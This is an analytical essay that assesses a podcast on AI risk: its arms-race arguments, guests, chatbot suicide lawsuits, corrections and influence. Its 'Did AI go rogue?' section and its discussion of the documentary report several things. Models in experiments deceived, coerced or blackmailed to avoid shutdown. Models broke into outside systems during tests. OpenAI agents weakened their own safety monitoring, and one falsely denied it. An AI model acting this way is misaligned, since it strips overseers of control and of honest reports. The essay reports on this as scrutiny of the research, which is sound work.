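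On 11 October 2026 Harris and Raskin joined 15 world leaders at Höfði House in Reykjavik, forty years to the day after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met there. The 1986 meeting ended without a deal, but the two men signed a missile treaty a year later. In an episode with Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, the Center for Humane Technology credited the 1986 meeting with making an end to the nuclear arms race "imaginable" and hoped for the same with AI. But Reagan and Gorbachev commanded the missiles they were discussing, while a comparable deal on AI would need agreement from the US and Chinese governments and the companies that own the models.

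### The case for winning

Ben Buchanan, the guest on 12 November 2026, disagrees with the show about what to fear most. He was President Biden's senior adviser on AI, helped write the original controls on AI chip exports to China, and attended the first US–China talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that AI may soon outperform people at almost every mental task and that whoever wields it will have power unlike any in history, so democracies must not lose to autocracies. They also warn that how democracies win may matter most, because AI will force them to choose between security and liberty, and between speed and caution.

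Their argument is about how bad it is to slow down alone, an outcome the worked example gave a mild payoff of 1. Suppose instead that losing to an authoritarian government is worth −5. Even if both sides believe that racing alone brings disaster, a country should now hold back only if it thinks there's more than a 70% chance that its rival will too, up from 25% with the original payoff. A country can also win without going as fast as possible. Chip controls slow down the other side, and a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. Buchanan prefers the word "competition" to "race", and he used the episode to propose regulation as well.

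The hosts asked whether AI development is a race between two nations or "a trap" that could catch everyone. If nobody can reliably control the most powerful systems, it matters little whose lab builds them first. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and a government that thinks its survival depends on winning will be reluctant to do that. Chip controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, which would weaken the supply chain that Fist and Egan want to monitor.

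Someone who fears a rival's AI more than their own country's will side with Buchanan, and someone who thinks neither country can control what it builds will side with the hosts. Both could still support some of the same policies, such as Egan and Fist's proposal that the US make location checks a condition of exporting chips. The checks would hinder smuggling to China and help to verify a future treaty.

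### Calls for a slowdown

By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown, according to Fist. Harris summarized a letter from Anthropic as also saying that a lab that slowed down alone would only give up its lead. In September, weeks after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call. Harris discussed the news on 17 September in an episode titled "The Most Hopeful (And Concerning) Moment Yet in AI".

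The theory predicts all of this, because each lab in a prisoner's dilemma would like everyone to slow down and none wants to go first. But a company that didn't intend to slow down would also find it useful to say these things.

A lab that actually slowed down alone would be a harder test for the theory. No lab does that in the one-round game with the original payoffs, so even a short voluntary delay would count against the theory's strict version and suggest that executives have some freedom to choose.

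Such a delay might still do little to reduce the danger if rivals carry on, even if the company gives up a lot. That outcome would fit the hosts' third rule, which is about coordination, better than the idea that incentives decide everything. There would be stronger evidence against the theory if a leading lab stopped for a year while its rivals overtook it, or if those rivals stopped too without any way to check on one another.

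## Who is heard on the show, and how has it been received?

Buchanan was an unusual guest because most people who discuss AI on the show explain or expand on a danger that Harris and Raskin already believe in.

Some guests have left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing millions of dollars in stock options when he quit OpenAI to warn people about where AI was heading. In 2025 he discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligent systems take control from humans within a few years. The Center for Humane Technology told listeners they didn't have to agree with his forecast to see that the incentives could lead to "a very bad place". That's reasonable, but it lets the show air an alarming forecast without defending it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, spoke about employees' right to warn the public.

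Other guests work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited scientist in the field, appeared in February 2026 in a discussion recorded at Davos. He worries about models that develop goals of their own, and he has set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to design advanced AI that is safe from the start. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, questions AI models about their behavior somewhat as a therapist would, and he has concluded that they see the world very differently from people. But training shapes how a model describes itself, so its answers are weak evidence of what happens inside it.

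Guests who founded companies include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and argued on the show that AI has to be contained, and the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI. The State Department had commissioned a report from Gladstone on the national security risk of uncontrollable AI.

Scholars of work and society tend to worry instead about what happens if AI does what its makers want. The economist Daron Acemoglu discussed how to make AI work with employees rather than against them. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued that even if AI makes a society rich, the wealth may not be shared, and people whose work no longer matters may lose their dignity. He compared the promise of abundance to politicians' past promises about globalization. The therapist Esther Perel discussed intimacy.

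Molly Kinder, an economist, has been on the show twice. In December 2025 she and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School discussed how AI was already affecting the job market. In August 2026 she predicted a "messy middle", in which AI disrupts some kinds of work badly and others much less. She thinks governments should plan for that now instead of waiting for economists to settle whether mass unemployment is coming. Her prediction is more useful than most about AI and jobs, because a government can prepare for disruption in particular occupations without knowing the answer to that question.

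### How often do guests disagree?

Of the 24 episodes released in 2026 up to 12 November, 19 feature someone other than the hosts and CHT's own staff. Judging by the episodes' descriptions, that person clearly disputes one of the hosts' main premises in two of the 19. One is Buchanan's episode, and in the other Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, debates the merits of an AI pause with Raskin. The Hoffman episode was republished from *Possible*, a podcast he hosts with Aria Finger, so Raskin was the guest.

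Two is probably an undercount, because a short description can leave out a ten-minute argument. Amadae rejected the game theory the hosts often use, though she shared their conclusion that rivals should cooperate. Sam Hammond, an economist who puts innovation first, appeared in 2025, and the Center for Humane Technology stressed their shared mission when introducing him.

None of the 2026 episode descriptions names a guest who works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or one who thinks the hosts' central fear, losing control of AI, is mistaken. A regular listener that year would have heard the case against that fear mostly from the hosts. The show has had other kinds of skeptics, including Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models.

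### Two deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversations with companion chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, alleges that the chatbots drew him into sexual and romantic exchanges, and that no meaningful safeguard activated when he wrote about suicide. She argues that the company recklessly designed a product that imitates people and then marketed it to children.

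In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling on speech may help other families, but a settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

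The suit over Adam Raine's death concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. Raine began using it for homework in September 2024 and died the following April. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer said the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

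OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals also suggest that the system detected the danger many times and continued the conversations, which weakens them as a defense. The earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger defense on causation, though a product can still be unsafe for someone who was already vulnerable.

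The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the suits against OpenAI that will proceed together in San Francisco. In August 2026 the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

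CHT had a part in both cases. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on Garcia's suit, CHT researched Character.AI's design for her lawyers and taught them how the technology works. Its work for the Raines' lawyers included publicity as well as technical advice. In its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, CHT writes that it "helped launch" the case and "drove vital messaging" about chatbot design.

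The episode on Raine came out on 26 August 2025, the day his parents filed suit. CHT titled it "How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death", stating as fact the main point in dispute. Raskin's guest was Camille Carlton, CHT's own policy director. The episode notes include a disclaimer that nobody on the episode was speaking for the family or its lawyers, but they don't mention that CHT was advising those lawyers. CHT did describe its role as that of a consultant in a January 2026 correction, after Raskin had called it an expert witness in such cases. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, has also been a guest, and she and Carlton issued a CHT statement welcoming the May 2025 ruling.

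Because CHT was involved in the cases, it knows them in more detail than most podcasters do. But listeners were also hearing one side's account from people who had helped that side prepare, and CHT should have disclosed this in the notes to the Raine episode.

The show has also had more independent guests on the subject, including Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who study how chatbots affect long-term users. Such research can also show which designs make the harm worse. CHT has started a program, Humane Evals, to collect more of this evidence, and Raskin presented it on the show in August 2026.

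### Did AI go rogue?

On 14 August 2025, Tristan Harris interviewed the Gladstone founders about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. According to the description in Center for Humane Technology's *"Rogue AI" Used to be a Science Fiction Trope. Not Anymore* (2025), every frontier AI system will, in certain scenarios, "deceive, cheat, or coerce" its operators when it's worried about being shut down, retrained or replaced.

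At the time, most of the evidence came from experiments by Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, in which researchers gave models a reason to misbehave and watched what they did. Such tests can show that a model is capable of deception, but not how often it would deceive people in ordinary use. The episode's title therefore left out an important qualification, "in certain scenarios". Harris had also imagined a power-seeking AI asking a user for access to their computer, and the producers corrected him by noting that there were no documented cases of an AI going rogue and doing that.

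A year later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four real cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

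OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune (October 2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

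These incidents support the episode's main warning, that AI systems would act against their makers' wishes outside a carefully staged experiment. They give much less support to its explanation of why. Anthropic's models acted this way because they were too persistent in finishing their tasks, not because they were avoiding being shut down or replaced. The false denial at OpenAI comes closest to what Harris and his guests described, but even there the company thought excessive persistence might be the cause, though it had no satisfying explanation.

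The motive affects what would help. Developers can restrain an overeager agent with tighter permissions and better-isolated tests. A model that hides its aims to survive is much harder to deal with, because it may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

### Thirty-five corrections

The show released 12 episodes between 4 June and 12 November 2026, and the producers published 35 corrections and clarifications for them. Only one episode, a conversation with the broadcaster Krista Tippett, had none. About 20 of the 35 concern things the hosts said, and the rest concern things guests said.

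Roughly 25 are slips of date, name or wording, or small points of context. Buchanan, for instance, said GPT-2 came out in June 2019 instead of February. The other ten or so could change what a listener thinks of an argument. In the worst, from the October episode on transhumanism, Harris called the writer Daniel Faggella an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Faggella does want humanity to create a "worthy successor", but the Center for Humane Technology acknowledged that he has also argued strongly for slowing AI down and governing it more strictly, which is the main policy Harris himself supports.

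The hosts' more serious errors mostly made their case look stronger than it was. In June, Raskin said that chatbots are better than any human at talking people out of conspiracy theories. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the study he had in mind found them very slightly more persuasive than human experts. In September, Harris attributed a quote about an OpenAI incident to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, but it came from one contributor's personal newsletter. The October episode from Iceland gave a figure of 50 petabytes for the investigation of that incident. This was the size of the whole archive OpenAI was searching, including training records, rather than the size of the messages its agents had exchanged.

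Few podcasts publish this much about their own mistakes, and the producers deserve credit for it. But the hosts sometimes repeat errors that the producers have already corrected. In April 2026 the producers pointed out that Spain's ban on social media for teenagers still needed parliamentary approval. Two months later Raskin cited Spain as a country that had already banned it. In January they corrected Raskin for calling *The Day After* the most-watched television event in history, and in October they corrected Harris for much the same claim. The corrections are occasionally wrong too. In 2025 the producers changed the date of the Lincoln–Douglas debates from 1862 to 1859, but the debates took place in 1858.

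This kind of fact-checking works best on claims that someone can look up, and it doesn't catch an episode title written as if the outcome of a lawsuit were known, or a guest list of people who almost all agree with each other.

### Listeners and *The AI Doc*

In June 2026, the show had an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 on Apple Podcasts, from 1,696 ratings. Castbox, a much smaller podcast app, listed 7,523 subscribers and 217,530 plays in late 2025. Neither number measures the show's total audience, and people who rate a podcast have usually chosen to keep listening to it. Castbox comments are less flattering. One listener complained of a "patronizing tone", and another mocked the idea that a chatbot had abused Setzer.

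Critics have paid more attention to *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in US theaters on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks people across the field whether AI will ruin his child's future. Harris approached the producers after ChatGPT came out, and they decided on the subject after watching The AI Dilemma. The producers gave the podcast an interview four days before the release, and the Center for Humane Technology told listeners to take their friends and family to see the film.

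Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had attacked Harris's 2023 talk, reviewed the film for Techdirt in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. Weiss-Blatt argues that Roher gives predictions of extinction the same standing as the views of leading computer scientists, and casts Harris as a moderate between pessimists and enthusiasts. Yet CHT had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The film ends by directing viewers to a campaign website that CHT is involved with.

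In April 2026 the show interviewed Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, about why superintelligence won't cure cancer. The show notes list her employer but don't mention the grant, which listeners would reasonably want to know about.

Weiss-Blatt's factual objections vary in quality. In the film, an interviewee says that a model in an Anthropic experiment learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had pressured the model and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. This is a good correction, because viewers needed to know how artificial the setup was, even if nobody had trained the model to commit blackmail.

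Another objection is to the line that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists consumer protection, civil rights and other laws that already cover AI. The line is crude, but the list doesn't fully refute it, because many of those laws apply after something has gone wrong, while a health inspector can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill.

The weakest charge is that Harris has argued against using AI to treat cancer. The evidence is a 2023 interview in which he said he wouldn't have saved his mother if it meant everyone would go extinct a year later. Hardly anyone would make that trade, and refusing it doesn't imply any view of medical AI in general.

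The film's producers defend it as an attempt to make room for radically different perspectives, and the choice of interviewees partly supports that. Roher interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two prominent AI enthusiasts, and two critics of the industry, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. That is a wider range than the podcast had in 2026. Reviewers whom Techdirt quotes or summarizes praised the film's energy, scope and access, and their most common complaint was that Roher didn't push his subjects hard enough. One thought the long stretches of unchallenged predictions, both hopeful and fearful, played like an advertisement for AI. The questioning does seem to have been too soft, but it didn't favor only the pessimists.

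### Access and influence

Harris testified about disinformation to a House committee in January 2020, well before the show turned to AI. In September 2023 he joined Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and others at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which Senator Chuck Schumer held behind closed doors. The forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but not to a comprehensive AI law, and so many people took part that it's hard to trace any part of the roadmap to Harris.

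In 2026 he met Pope Leo XIV shortly before the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that warns about AI. The timing doesn't establish that he influenced it, because the Vatican could just as easily have wanted an ally to help spread a text it had already written.

The chatbot lawsuits offer better evidence. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children, and one commissioner opened his statement on the order with Adam Raine's story. The attorneys general of California and Delaware mentioned Raine in a letter to OpenAI. These officials were responding to a case that CHT had helped publicize. But the parents themselves sued and testified, and newspapers and television brought the story to far more people than the podcast did.

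CHT makes a stronger claim about the Character.AI case, writing that the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in 2025 "directly" reflect a change in attitudes that high-profile lawsuits had set off. That's plausible, but legislators had other reasons to act, including teenagers' rapidly growing use of chatbots. A sponsor crediting the case, or bill text taken from CHT's proposals, would be much stronger evidence.
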